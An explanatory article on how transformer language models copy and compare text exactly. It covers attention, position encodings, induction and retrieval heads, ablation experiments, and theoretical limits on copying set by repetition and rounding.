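# Exact Copying and Comparison of Text by Transformers

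## What counts as copying or comparing text exactly?

Exact copying means reproducing a text character by character, in order, and then stopping. Exact comparison means deciding whether two texts agree in every character. Ordinary programs do both with simple loops. To copy a file, a program reads one unit of data, writes it to another place and moves to the next until it reaches a known length. To compare two files, it reads both one unit at a time until it finds a difference or reaches the end. Both loops use the same instructions whatever the text contains, and a longer file takes more time but is copied or compared just as accurately.

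Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do these jobs differently, by predicting text. People ask them to quote a clause from a contract, copy an account number from one document into another, or confirm that two drafts are the same. Most current models are transformers, a kind of neural network with no built-in instruction for copying or testing equality, so they have to learn these abilities in training. Nothing guarantees that the learned abilities are content-independent, meaning that they work equally well whatever the text says, however it repeats and whichever symbols it uses.

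### How a transformer writes text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens in an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Some tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, tend to merge neighboring 0s and 1s into a single token. For this reason, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds some of its copying tests from the blocks 000 and 111. A model that copies a string of digits may therefore be working with units quite different from the digits a reader sees.

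Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "So long and thanks for", the model in Jurafsky and Martin's example gives *all* a probability of 0.44 and *the* 0.33. If the software running the model picks *all*, it adds that word to the text and runs the model again, and *the* now has a probability of 0.77. The software can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the correct token has a probability of 0.9999 at every step of copying a text, greedy decoding makes no errors, while random drawing makes about one error in 10,000 tokens. With either method, a wrong token stays in the text and becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

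The context window is the prompt and output tokens that the model can take into account at once. It can hold hundreds of thousands of words or more. In a copying task, the source and the copy both have to fit, so the text takes up twice the space.

Attention is the mechanism by which one position in the text draws on earlier positions, and in a transformer any copy from the prompt has to pass through it. An earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), describes attention as a weighted sum. For every token the network computes three vectors, or lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and divides by a constant to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.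 The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

scoreⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

weightⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / Σₘ exp(scoreₘ)

output = Σⱼ weightⱼ vⱼ

Here q is the current query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value at position j, and d is the number of entries in a key. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A transformer runs many of these computations in parallel, in units called attention heads, and stacks the heads in roughly a dozen to a hundred layers.

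Softmax makes attention a soft lookup. A program that reads memory address 512 gets only the contents of that address, whereas attention returns a blend of everything in view, dominated at best by the right source token. If the right token has a score of 10 and two other tokens have scores of 0, it gets 0.9999 of the weight, but with 3,000 other tokens at 0, it gets only 0.88. The model can still write the correct token from such a blend if that token ranks above every alternative in the output, but the room for error can shrink as the text grows.

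These formulas don't depend on word order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "the cat sat on the mat" and "mat the on sat cat the", which attention alone could not distinguish. A position encoding adds the missing information about order.

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If the angle is 10 degrees per token, the rotations at positions 4 and 7 differ by 30 degrees, and so do those at positions 104 and 107. Position therefore affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. Real models use many angles at once. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) notes that RoPE is now the default.

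ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, lowers the attention scores of distant tokens without changing the queries or keys. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) multiply each token's distance from the current token by a slope fixed for each head, then subtract the result from that token's score. With eight heads, the slopes range from 1/2 to 1/256, so a token 100 places back loses 50 points in the steepest head and about 0.4 in the flattest.

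The remaining option, NoPE, adds no position encoding. Without it, a model that reads in both directions would fail on the scrambled sentence. A model that writes from left to right need not fail, because each token has access only to itself and the tokens before it, and that set grows by one at every step. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that the first layer of such a model can recover every token's position.

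Copying is awkward for all these schemes because the distance between a token and its copy depends on the length of the source. With three marker tokens between source and copy, each copied token is 23 places after its original when the source has 20 tokens, and 3,003 places after it when the source has 3,000. Wen and colleagues argue that RoPE and its relatives suit looking back by a fixed distance, and that a distance that changes with the length of the text is harder to learn.

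### Copies, comparisons and recitation

*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines exact copying strictly. The prompt consists of a start marker, a source string s₁, …, s_L, an end-of-input marker and a marker that calls for the copy. The model must then write s₁, …, s_L, followed by an end marker, under greedy decoding. It solves the task up to length N if the same parameters succeed on every string of at most N tokens, whatever repetition the string contains.

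*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition. It draws strings at random from some distribution and measures how often the first L output tokens differ from the source. Under this definition, a model that copies the string correctly and then keeps writing has made no mistake, and a model that always fails on some rare kind of string can still get a nearly perfect score.

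An exact copy must also end in the right place. When the source is 200 identical letters, the correct output at every step is that same letter until the last step, when it is the end marker. A model can get all 200 letters right by repetition and still have no way to determine when to stop. This matters because software often uses a model's output unchanged, and an extra letter makes a password fail just as a wrong letter does.

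The usual score is exact match, which counts an output as correct only if every token or character, including the stopping point, is right. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, apply it to contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, Python code and random strings in the style of cryptographic keys. In most of the errors they describe, the model either writes a plausible but wrong token partway through the passage or keeps writing after the passage should have ended.

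Scores that give partial credit can differ greatly from exact-match scores. A model that gets 299 of 300 characters right has 99.7% accuracy per character but an exact-match score of zero. Jelassi and colleagues attributed the sudden jumps in their learning curves partly to scoring whole strings, since the curves for single characters were smoother. The result can also depend on whether characters or tokens are compared. Six zeros may be written as two tokens of three or six tokens of one, so two strings can have the same characters but different tokens. For most practical purposes, matching characters is enough.

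In the comparison task, the model receives two strings and must answer "same" if they have equal length and match at every position, and "different" otherwise. Guessing scores 50% on a balanced comparison test, but almost zero on copying a long text. Very different pairs are also a weak test of exact comparison, because a rough impression of the content is enough to tell two unrelated contracts apart. If two versions of a 3,000-token contract differ in only one digit, the model must detect that digit to answer correctly. Similarity of meaning does not help with this and may mislead the model.

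Copying from the prompt is also distinct from reciting training data, as Jelassi and colleagues make explicit. A model that writes out a chapter of a novel that isn't in the prompt is drawing on its parameters, the numbers set during training. Researchers hold recitation to a looser standard. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) accepts near-verbatim matches because strict equality is too stringent for outputs of thousands of tokens. It requires only that a match be close and long enough to make memorization by far the most likely explanation. That standard suits the question of whether a model has memorized a book, but it would be useless for checking whether a model has copied a bank account number correctly. The two abilities can also interfere with each other. If a prompt contains a famous passage with one word changed, the model's parameters make the familiar word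 more likely, but only the altered word is correct.

### Four demands

Copying or comparison is content-independent if it works on text of any length, with any pattern of repetition, any symbols and any wording. A program's copy loop meets all four requirements without special handling, but a transformer may meet only some of them.

A model should copy or compare 30,000 tokens as accurately as 30, as long as the text fits in its context window. However, Kazemnejad and colleagues observe that the number of training examples drops sharply as sequences get longer, so models get less training on long sequences.

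Repetition makes it harder to keep track of position while copying. The last few words copied are usually enough to identify the current position in an ordinary paragraph, but in a server log that contains the same line forty times, they match forty positions. Wen and colleagues found that leading models become less accurate as the text gets longer and as it gets more repetitive.

A transformer starts from a separate learned vector for each token in its vocabulary, so skill at copying common English words may not carry over to rare characters or to the fragments that make up a random key. Improbable wording can also be hard to copy, even when every symbol is familiar. To copy "The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome", a model has to rank *Rome* above *Paris*, despite most of what it learned in training. Misspelled names and deliberately odd legal phrasing pose the same difficulty.

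These demands overlap because a long text in a small alphabet must repeat some stretches, even if nobody designed it to. For example, a string of 1,034 zeros and ones contains 1,025 stretches of ten symbols, but only 1,024 different stretches of that length exist, so at least one must occur twice.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model copies each token correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It then copies n tokens exactly with probability pⁿ. For a text of 3,000 tokens, or several pages, an accuracy of 99.99% per token gives an exact copy about 74% of the time, while 99.9% gives one about 5% of the time.

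| Accuracy per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

To copy 3,000 tokens exactly 99% of the time, the model can make only about one error per 300,000 tokens. Errors also accumulate in comparison if the model in effect compares each pair of tokens separately. If it wrongly reports a difference in one of every 10,000 matching pairs, it will report a difference between two identical 3,000-token texts about 26% of the time.

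There are reasons to doubt the initial assumption of independence. Zhang and colleagues measured the margin by which a model scores the correct source token above the highest-scoring alternative. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, most correctly copied tokens had a wide margin, and errors were concentrated where the margin was narrow. The risk of error in a given text may therefore depend more on how many narrow-margin tokens it has than on its length.

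Accuracy per token also predicts the share of exact copies less reliably when errors are clustered. Suppose 95 of 100 copies are flawless and the other five have 2% of their tokens wrong, perhaps because the model lost its place partway through. Accuracy per token is 99.9%, as in the top row of the table, but 95% of the copies are exact, whatever their length.

The table can also overestimate how often a long copy comes out exact, because it assumes that accuracy per token stays fixed as the text grows. Guo and colleagues cite work by Raju and Netrapalli that models how errors in attention accumulate with length in tasks such as reversing a list. If the same happens in copying, and p is the per-token accuracy measured on short texts, long copies will be exact less often than pⁿ.

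## How does a transformer find the next token to copy?

At each step of copying, a transformer has to locate the next source token. The best-understood mechanism for this is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads in different layers. If the current token is A and B followed A earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

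### The induction circuit

Suppose the source is K 7 Q 2 and the model has copied two tokens so far. With a bar for the marker between source and copy, the text reads

K 7 Q 2 | K 7

and the next token should be Q.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and adds a record of that predecessor to the token's vector. In a later layer, the induction head builds its query from the current token, 7, and its keys from the recorded predecessors.

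| Source token | Recorded predecessor | Matches the query 7? |
|---|---|---|
| K | start marker | no |
| 7 | K | no |
| Q | 7 | yes |
| 2 | Q | no |

Only Q has a matching key, so it gets most of the attention weight. The head's output then encodes Q, which raises Q's probability as the next token. Once Q is added to the text, it becomes the current token, and the same procedure raises the probability of 2.

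One layer would not be enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the Q in the source and the 7 in the copy start with no information in common. The previous-token head has to add information about the preceding 7 to Q's vector before a later head can match Q with the 7 in the copy.

Olsson and colleagues note that the circuit's rule applies whatever A and B are. The circuit has no stored table of which tokens tend to go together, and in this respect it is close to a program's copy loop. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing common phrases doesn't help.

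Matching the current token to an earlier occurrence isn't enough to determine where a copy begins and ends. At the first step, the current token is the marker that calls for the copy. It has no earlier occurrence to match, so the model has to learn to treat it like the source's start marker. At the last step, the match leads to whatever marker closes the source, which the model has to use as a signal to stop.

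### When the same context occurs twice

Now let the source be K 7 Q 7 M, again with K 7 already copied. The next token should be Q, but Q and M both have 7 as their recorded predecessor. Their keys match the query equally well, so the head splits its attention between them and promotes both.

If the model writes M after the first 7, the circuit continues from M, which is the end of the source. The copy then reads K 7 M, which is two tokens short, and nothing in it marks the gap. The model may also write Q again after K 7 Q 7 and so copy the same stretch twice.

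Matching on two tokens resolves this case, because K 7 comes before Q and Q 7 comes before M. But it fails on K 7 Q K 7 M, where K 7 comes before both Q and M. Matching on more tokens has the same problem, since a string can repeat a context of any length and follow it with a different token each time.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out how an induction circuit can use longer contexts. Several heads in the first layer each copy a token from a different distance back, so that every token's vector records the last k tokens before it. A head in the second layer then compares the latest k tokens with the k tokens recorded at each earlier place. If all k positions count equally, the attention weight of a place is proportional to

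exp(β × number of matching tokens)

where β is a learned strength. Suppose k is 4 and β is 3. A place that matches on all four tokens gets about 20 times the weight of a place that matches on three. That is a comfortable lead over one near match, but 20 near matches together get as much weight as the right place. A table whose rows differ in a single digit could easily contain that many.

A larger β would make the match stricter, but training doesn't always produce one. D'Angelo and colleagues trained their models to predict random sequences in which the last few tokens determine the probabilities of the next token, but not the token itself. Exact matches of a long context were rare in these sequences, and evidence from partial matches improved the predictions. The same is plausibly true of much ordinary text. In exact copying, however, partial matches only draw attention away from the correct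 token.

Larger models also seem to use more than the neighboring tokens to choose between occurrences. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) studied heads that, while the model reads a novel, copy what came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. In some of the cases where these heads were right, they usually copied from an occurrence that was not the most recent one, and usually none of the tokens before it matched those before the current token. Some broader cue, perhaps the topic of the passage, must have guided the choice. Such a cue could help distinguish two repeats in different chapters, but it would be little help with two identical lines in a log.

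### Copying by position

The methods so far all use context-based copying, which finds the place to copy from by matching recent tokens. Wen and colleagues contrast this with position-based copying, in which the model determines that its next token is number k and retrieves token k of the source. When copying K 7 Q 7 M, for example, the model retrieves Q as the third token, and the repeated 7 makes no difference.

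A program copies text by incrementing a position counter, but a transformer has no such counter. An attention head also cannot simply learn to look back a fixed distance, because the right distance changes with the length of the source.

A general solution takes at least two steps. First, each token in the source and the copy gets an index based on its distance from the marker before that text. A later head can then match equal indices. For a long source, that head has to distinguish index 412 from 411 and 413, even though such high indices were rare in training. Transformers with two layers can represent such a solution, as the next section explains, but training doesn't necessarily find it.

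### Which method do trained models use?

Repeated text disrupts context-based copying but not position-based copying, so it can help show which method a transformer uses. Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters, then tested it on strings in which they had overwritten one n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) with a copy of another from the same string. The two copies were usually followed by different letters.

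Duplicates of up to four letters had little effect on the share of strings copied correctly, but longer duplicates lowered it. The results closely matched those of a simple program that looks up the last five letters in the source and outputs the letter that follows them. Duplicates of any length would not have affected a model that copied by position.

Two features of the experiment favored matching. First, the model used Hard-ALiBi, a position encoding under which some heads see only the last few tokens and others see the whole text without position information. Second, the training strings did little to favor a better method, because the chance that any five-letter run occurs twice in a random string of 50 letters is only about 1 in 11,000.

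Wen and colleagues found that training data had a similar effect on copying strings of two symbols. Models trained on evenly mixed strings copied such strings perfectly but did poorly when one symbol was much more common, which makes long repeats more frequent. Training on the uneven strings largely fixed this for strings of the lengths seen in training.

To see how such a model copies, Wen and colleagues plotted the attention of a small one that used RoPE and had two heads in its first layer and one in its second. It had trained on uneven strings of 1 to 100 tokens. The plots show its attention on a string that it failed to copy, although the string's length was within that range. In the first layer, some of the attention went to the markers around the source and the copy, as one would expect if the model were measuring positions from them. Some went to tokens a fixed distance back, which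 the researchers take as a sign of context matching. In the second layer, the head attended to the correct source token but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens nearby.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the model mixes position-based and context-based copying, and they conjecture that frontier models do the same. The plots support the claim about the small model, though attention alone doesn't show how much each pattern contributed to the output. The evidence for frontier models is indirect. Their accuracy falls as the text gets longer, which should make position-based copying harder, and as it gets more repetitive, which should make context-based copying harder.

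Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (*Born a Transformer*, 2025) studied where copying errors begin in larger pretrained models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5. The models copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of placeholder Latin, with shuffled words and some repeated sentences. The researchers called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different points in the paragraph. They aligned each nearly correct copy with its source and noted the last correct token before every error.

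Almost all of these tokens were ambiguous. For example, one source ended with "tempora magnam" and a full stop, but *velit* had followed *magnam* earlier in the paragraph. The model wrote *velit* instead of the full stop, then repeated the closing sentence.

An ambiguous token occurs at least twice by definition, so even randomly placed errors would often follow one. Still, a matching circuit would produce this pattern, with hardly any errors after tokens that have only one possible continuation. With the same prompts, the smaller Llama and Qwen models copied 500 passages of similar length from recent scientific papers without a mistake, so neither the length nor the instructions explain the errors.

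### Forward and backward copying

Veitsman and colleagues also asked models to copy strings in reverse. The first half of the circuit can stay the same, because each token already carries a record of its predecessor. In the second half, an anti-induction head instead matches the current token to its earlier occurrence and retrieves the predecessor recorded there. If the source is K 7 Q 2 and the reversed copy has reached Q, the head finds the Q in the source and retrieves 7.

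| | What the head matches with the current token | What it retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | the recorded predecessor | the token itself |
| Anti-induction head | the token itself | the recorded predecessor |

Veitsman and colleagues found that pretrained models copied strings better forward than backward in every comparison, although nothing in the architecture makes either direction harder and the theory they use predicts equal performance. The strings had 10 to 50 letters and digits, with 1,500 test strings at each length. Forward copying was nearly perfect, even with repeated characters. It was still better than backward copying when the prompt contained only examples and no words such as "reverse".

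In a more practical task, the Llama models also reproduced lists of changes to a software project almost perfectly in the given order, but were less accurate when they had to list the changes from last to first.

The likely cause is the training text. People often repeat a name or a phrase in the same order and almost never in reverse, so induction helps predict ordinary text far more than anti-induction does. This fits Veitsman and colleagues' finding that induction heads were stronger and more common inside the models.

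Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) removed the gap between forward and backward copying. The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters separately on each direction, using strings without repeated tokens. After training on inputs of up to 100 tokens, it copied perfectly in both directions on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. Forward training had strengthened the induction heads, and backward training the anti-induction heads. The model could therefore learn either direction, and pretraining had given it more practice in one. Fine-tuning did not do the same for strings with repeated tokens (see the section on longer strings).

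To check that these heads do the copying, the researchers disabled each kind in turn. They first ran the model with each source token cut off from its predecessor and saved the keys and values. In a second run, they replaced the normal keys with the saved ones wherever a head searched the source for a copied token's successor. This kept the heads from matching on the recorded predecessor but let them do their other work. For anti-induction heads, they replaced the values instead of the keys.

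In the pretrained models, blocking induction severely impaired forward copying and hardly affected backward copying, and blocking anti-induction did the reverse. In the fine-tuned models, accuracy fell to zero in the affected direction and didn't change in the other. This is strong evidence that forward copying depends on matching predecessors, since a working position-based method would probably have kept accuracy above zero. But the test strings had at most ten letters and no repeats, so matching was always enough. The experiment doesn't show whether models fall back on positions when the source contains repeats.

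### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Researchers find induction heads in tests with repeated strings. They also study heads in a more common task, finding a passage in a long document and quoting it. They hide a short answer in a large amount of irrelevant text, ask a question about it and record where each head attends while the model writes the answer. They score each head by the fraction of the answer's tokens it copies, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) explains. A head copies a token if, while the model writes that token, the head gives its highest attention to the same token in the hidden passage. A head that copies seven tokens of a ten-token answer scores 0.7.

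The heads with the highest scores are called retrieval heads. They typically make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which masking these heads, but not others, sharply reduced factual accuracy on long documents.

Researchers disagree about how retrieval heads relate to induction heads. Veitsman and colleagues treat induction and anti-induction heads as types of retrieval head. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* argues that the two groups need not contain the same heads, because an induction head responds to a local repeat while a retrieval head responds to a question. Part of the disagreement comes from the retrieval score, which measures where a head attends but not whether it found the token by context, by position or by the meaning of the question.

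A model can also carry over the meaning of a passage without its exact tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) separated the heads that copy tokens from the heads that copy meaning. They took each head's output from a prompt with a repeated sequence and inserted it into a prompt without the repeat. If this raised the probability of the next random token, the head was copying tokens. If it raised the probability of the second token of an upcoming word before the model had written the first token, the head was probably carrying the whole word.

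Token heads and concept heads attend to different parts of a word. For example, the tokenizer of Llama-2-7b splits *windowpane* into *window*, *p* and *ane*. When *windowpane* is the next word to copy, token heads attend to *window*, whereas concept heads attend to *ane*, where the model has the whole word available. Concept heads also don't depend on language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of these heads from a prompt for translating a word from Spanish into Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese translation of the Spanish word.

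The researchers next disabled each kind of head while the model copied or translated lists of ten words. Without its top token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still translate and give synonyms. Without its top concept heads, it got worse at translation and synonyms but could still copy random tokens. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but disabling token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9b.

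With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it should have copied. It dropped "not without pleasure" from one of them and changed "comments to his lines" into "comments on his lines". In the same condition, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop more compactly. These errors are hard to notice because the output reads well and means almost the same as the original.

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) produced a similar slip in Qwen3-8B without disabling any heads. They gave the model short prompts that contained a person's name and asked for the name. They blocked the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the position that writes the answer attend to it directly. Almost half the time, the model answered with different tokens for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien".

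When the words around a name could not access it, the model often recovered only who the name referred to, even though it still had access to the exact tokens. On the two prompts that this change harmed most, giving the surrounding words access to the name in only two early layers restored much of the exact copying. Exact copying therefore depends on information that the surrounding words pick up in early layers, much as an induction head depends on information written by a previous-token head.

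### What removing heads can show

A group of heads contributes to copying if removing it makes copying fail but removing the same number of random heads does not. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) applied this test to models predicting artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, while removing random heads made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model also got much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so other parts of it could partly perform the task.

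Crosbie and Shutova found that removing even a few induction heads from the larger models Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B reduced performance on abstract pattern recognition by up to about 32% (*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*).

Removing attention heads can greatly reduce a model's ability to copy even when that ability also depends on other components. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared the strongest induction head in several small models with the feed-forward block in the same layer, which processes each token separately and moves no information between positions. In the smallest model, removing the head lowered a score for completing repeated sequences by 1.41, and removing the block lowered it by 2.16. The head finds the token to copy, but completing the sequence also depends on the block.

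Copying also depends on more than a few heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads one at a time, starting with those that had the lowest copying scores. The model's total copying capacity fell almost in a straight line from the first removal. If only a few specialized heads did the copying, capacity would have stayed level until near the end.

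If a model can still copy text after some of its heads are removed, those heads may have helped with copying before. Llama-2-7b copied lists of English words as well without its token heads as without its concept heads, because either kind is enough for familiar words. A test on ordinary English can therefore miss the loss of exact copying, which shows up only with meaningless text, such as a random key.

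## Is there a transformer that copies every string?

Some setting of a transformer's parameters may copy perfectly even if training never reaches it. Theorists either construct such a setting or prove that none exists. Their results on copying seem contradictory at first because they rest on different assumptions about string length, model width, arithmetic precision and position encoding.

### Matching n-grams

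Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings if no n-gram repeats within them. Their construction is an idealized induction circuit with Hard-ALiBi. The first layer encodes the last n tokens at each position, and the second finds the matching code in the source.

A larger n makes repeats less likely, and the model's width (the length of its vector for each token) only has to grow in proportion to n log D, where D is the number of different tokens in the text. The construction then handles strings of up to Dⁿ tokens, so the maximum length can grow exponentially with the width.

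The model's chance of making an error is less than the chance that the string contains a repeated n-gram. For a string of L tokens drawn evenly at random, that chance is below

L² / Dⁿ

because the string has fewer than L² pairs of places where an n-gram could start, and each pair matches with probability 1/Dⁿ. For 300 random letters, L² is 90,000. The bound is about 20% with n = 4 and 0.8% with n = 5. With only two symbols, five-token contexts repeat constantly, and n has to reach 24 before the bound drops below 1%.

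| Length of random string | Smallest n for a bound under 1%, 26 letters | Smallest n for a bound under 1%, 2 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 (0.76%) | 24 (0.54%) |
| 3,000 | 7 (0.11%) | 30 (0.84%) |

The smaller alphabet requires the model to use symbols from much further back, but not to be much wider, since five letters and 24 binary symbols both take about 24 bits to write out.

The theorem also applies to text that isn't random, but its guarantee may be empty there. If every document in a collection contains a 40-token line twice, the chance of a repeated n-gram is 100% for any n up to 40. A larger n solves that case, but a run of 300 identical letters has a repeated n-gram for every n up to 299, because its first 299 letters match its last 299. The theorem also doesn't cover when the transformer stops, because Jelassi and colleagues score only the first L tokens of the output.

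### One layer or two

Copying by position would avoid the problem with repeats, but Wen and colleagues argue that one layer can't do it with the usual position encodings. Their result covers every shift-invariant encoding, including RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE. In these encodings, the attention score depends only on the two tokens and the distance between them.

Copying is again difficult because the distance back to the right token depends on the length of the source. In a single layer, the query comes from the current token alone, which contains no information about that length. The head therefore has to weigh distances the same way for short and long sources, and weights that pick out the right token at one length will favor a wrong token at another.

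According to Wen and colleagues, this already makes it impossible to copy every binary string of up to five symbols. Their formal model is a single attention head whose result goes straight to the output weights. The theorem therefore limits what one lookup can do, and widening the head doesn't help.

A second layer removes the obstacle. Wen and colleagues also constructed a two-layer transformer with RoPE that copies every binary string up to a chosen length, however repetitive. The first layer computes features that depend on position, and the second uses them to line up each place in the copy with its place in the source. The width stays constant. What has to grow is the size of the parameters: if ρ is a limit on their overall magnitude, the model can copy strings up to a length proportional to

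ρ² / log ρ

so doubling ρ nearly quadruples the length. The construction also needs RoPE angles chosen to suit, and it assumes exact arithmetic. The model succeeds if it gives the right symbol a probability above one half at every step, and it never has to stop.

Wen and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that models with several layers could copy by position, so training must be the reason they don't. That is plausible for short strings but less certain for long ones, because real models round their numbers and must also stop copying.

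The limit on one layer depends on the position encoding too. Wen and colleagues propose 2D-RoPE, which treats text as a grid. Each token has a row number, which goes up by one after every line break, and a column number, which starts again at zero. Half of the rotations in a head then encode the distance in rows and the other half the distance in columns. Suppose the source and the copy stand on consecutive lines, each after a two-token label:

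Input : K 7 Q 7 M

Output : K 7 Q

The current token, Q, is in column 4, and the token to copy next is the 7 in column 5 of the row above. The target is always one row up and one column to the right, however long the source is, so a single layer can find it.

The proof for 2D-RoPE does not need carefully chosen angles. With 200 dimensions and large enough parameters, at least 99.5% of random choices work, and the length the model can copy grows as a power of ρ. But the theorem covers only sources without line breaks. If the source has 12 lines, the target is 12 rows up, so the distance again depends on the source. Wen and colleagues also describe a version that learns its own coordinates instead of relying on line breaks.

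### How rounding hides the length of a run

Stopping is a separate difficulty, and Guo and colleagues proved that some transformers cannot overcome it. Their theorem applies to models in which position affects the computation only through a number, depending on distance, that the model adds to or subtracts from each attention score. Beyond some distance, that number must stay constant. NoPE fits because it adds nothing, and Hard-ALiBi fits if its windows are short enough. ALiBi fits only if the software computes the penalty for each distance by adding the slope to the previous penalty and rounding. The theorem does not cover RoPE, or ALiBi when the software multiplies slope by distance directly.

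The theorem also assumes that every number has p bits, the computer rounds after each operation, no number overflows, and each head adds its softmax terms one at a time from left to right.

A count kept by adding in this way can get stuck. A calculator that keeps three significant digits can count by ones to 1,000, but 1,001 rounds back to 1,000, so the count stays there. Likewise, in bfloat16, a 16-bit binary number format common in machine learning, counting by ones gets stuck at 256. In general, repeatedly adding the same number to a p-bit sum must stop changing it after at most 2ᵖ additions, because the sum can take at most 2ᵖ values.

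Now suppose the source is a long run of the letter b and the model has already copied many of them. When a head attends from the latest b, it adds up three stretches of text in order:

- the prompt and the first few copied letters, which are so far back that the distance term has become constant;
- a long middle stretch of b's with identical keys, values and distance terms;
- the most recent b's, which always stand at the same short distances.

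Copying another b only lengthens the middle stretch. Once that stretch has 2ᵖ letters, its contribution and the head's output stop changing, so the first layer outputs exactly the same vector for every further b. The next layer therefore also receives a long run of identical vectors, and the same argument applies. After the last layer, the next-token scores are bit-for-bit identical whether the copy has 5,000 b's or 5,001.

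To finish a copy of L letters, the model must write another b after L − 1 letters and the end marker after L letters. If the run is long enough for the scores to be identical at both steps, the model writes the same token both times. It therefore either makes a mistake before finishing the copy, or writes the last b correctly and then keeps writing b until its context window is full.

A wider model fares no better, because every entry of every head's sum gets stuck in the same way. Extra layers delay the problem but don't remove it. For a NoPE model with D layers, the scores stop changing at the latest after

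D × 2ᵖ

repetitions. With six layers and 8-bit arithmetic that is 1,536. With 32 layers and 16-bit arithmetic it is 2,097,152, longer than most context windows. The true point can come much earlier, as the example of bfloat16 suggests, but software that keeps its running sums in 32 bits can count by ones to 16,777,216.

Given these figures, the theorem's mechanism seems unlikely to explain the failures of current models, which can write too many letters when copying a run of a few hundred. Most of those models use RoPE, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Guo and colleagues note a resemblance between the two kinds of failure, and they leave open whether the argument extends to other ways of adding up the terms.

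With exact arithmetic, even a transformer without position encoding (NoPE) could in principle tell runs of different lengths apart. If a marker and k identical letters all get equal attention, the marker's share is 1/(k + 1), which shrinks with every added letter. Rounding erases the difference between one long run and a slightly longer one. The proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that a model without position encoding can recover positions therefore doesn't conflict with this one.

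### Copying with remainders

Guo and colleagues then asked how a low-precision model could keep track of its place. RoPE changes how much attention each token gets, but not the values that attention collects. If all the source tokens are b, shifting attention among them doesn't change the result. Their design also rotates the values, so that what a head returns from a marker depends on how far away the marker is. They take this operation from earlier work by Su, who called it VO-RoPE.

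Each head in the first layer puts all its attention on one marker. This is the start marker while the model processes the source, and the marker that triggers the copy afterwards. The vector the head returns turns like a clock hand, advancing by a fixed angle with each token and coming full circle after q tokens, where q is a prime number. Its direction therefore gives the token's offset (its distance from the marker) modulo q, which is the remainder after dividing by q.

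With periods 3 and 5, a token at offset 7 has remainders 1 and 2. No other offset from 0 to 14 has this pair. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders for a set of different primes distinguish all offsets smaller than the product of the primes, which here is 15. Offset 22 is 15 further on and has the same remainders, so the model cannot distinguish it from offset 7.

The second layer finds the next token to copy. If the model has copied six tokens, the current token is at offset 6 in the copy and the next one is at offset 7 in the source. The layer turns each of its clock hands forward by one step and compares them with the hands stored at every earlier position. Up to a scale factor, a position's score is

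score = Σ over periods q of [cos(2π(offset − target)/q) − 1]

which is zero if all the remainders match and negative otherwise.

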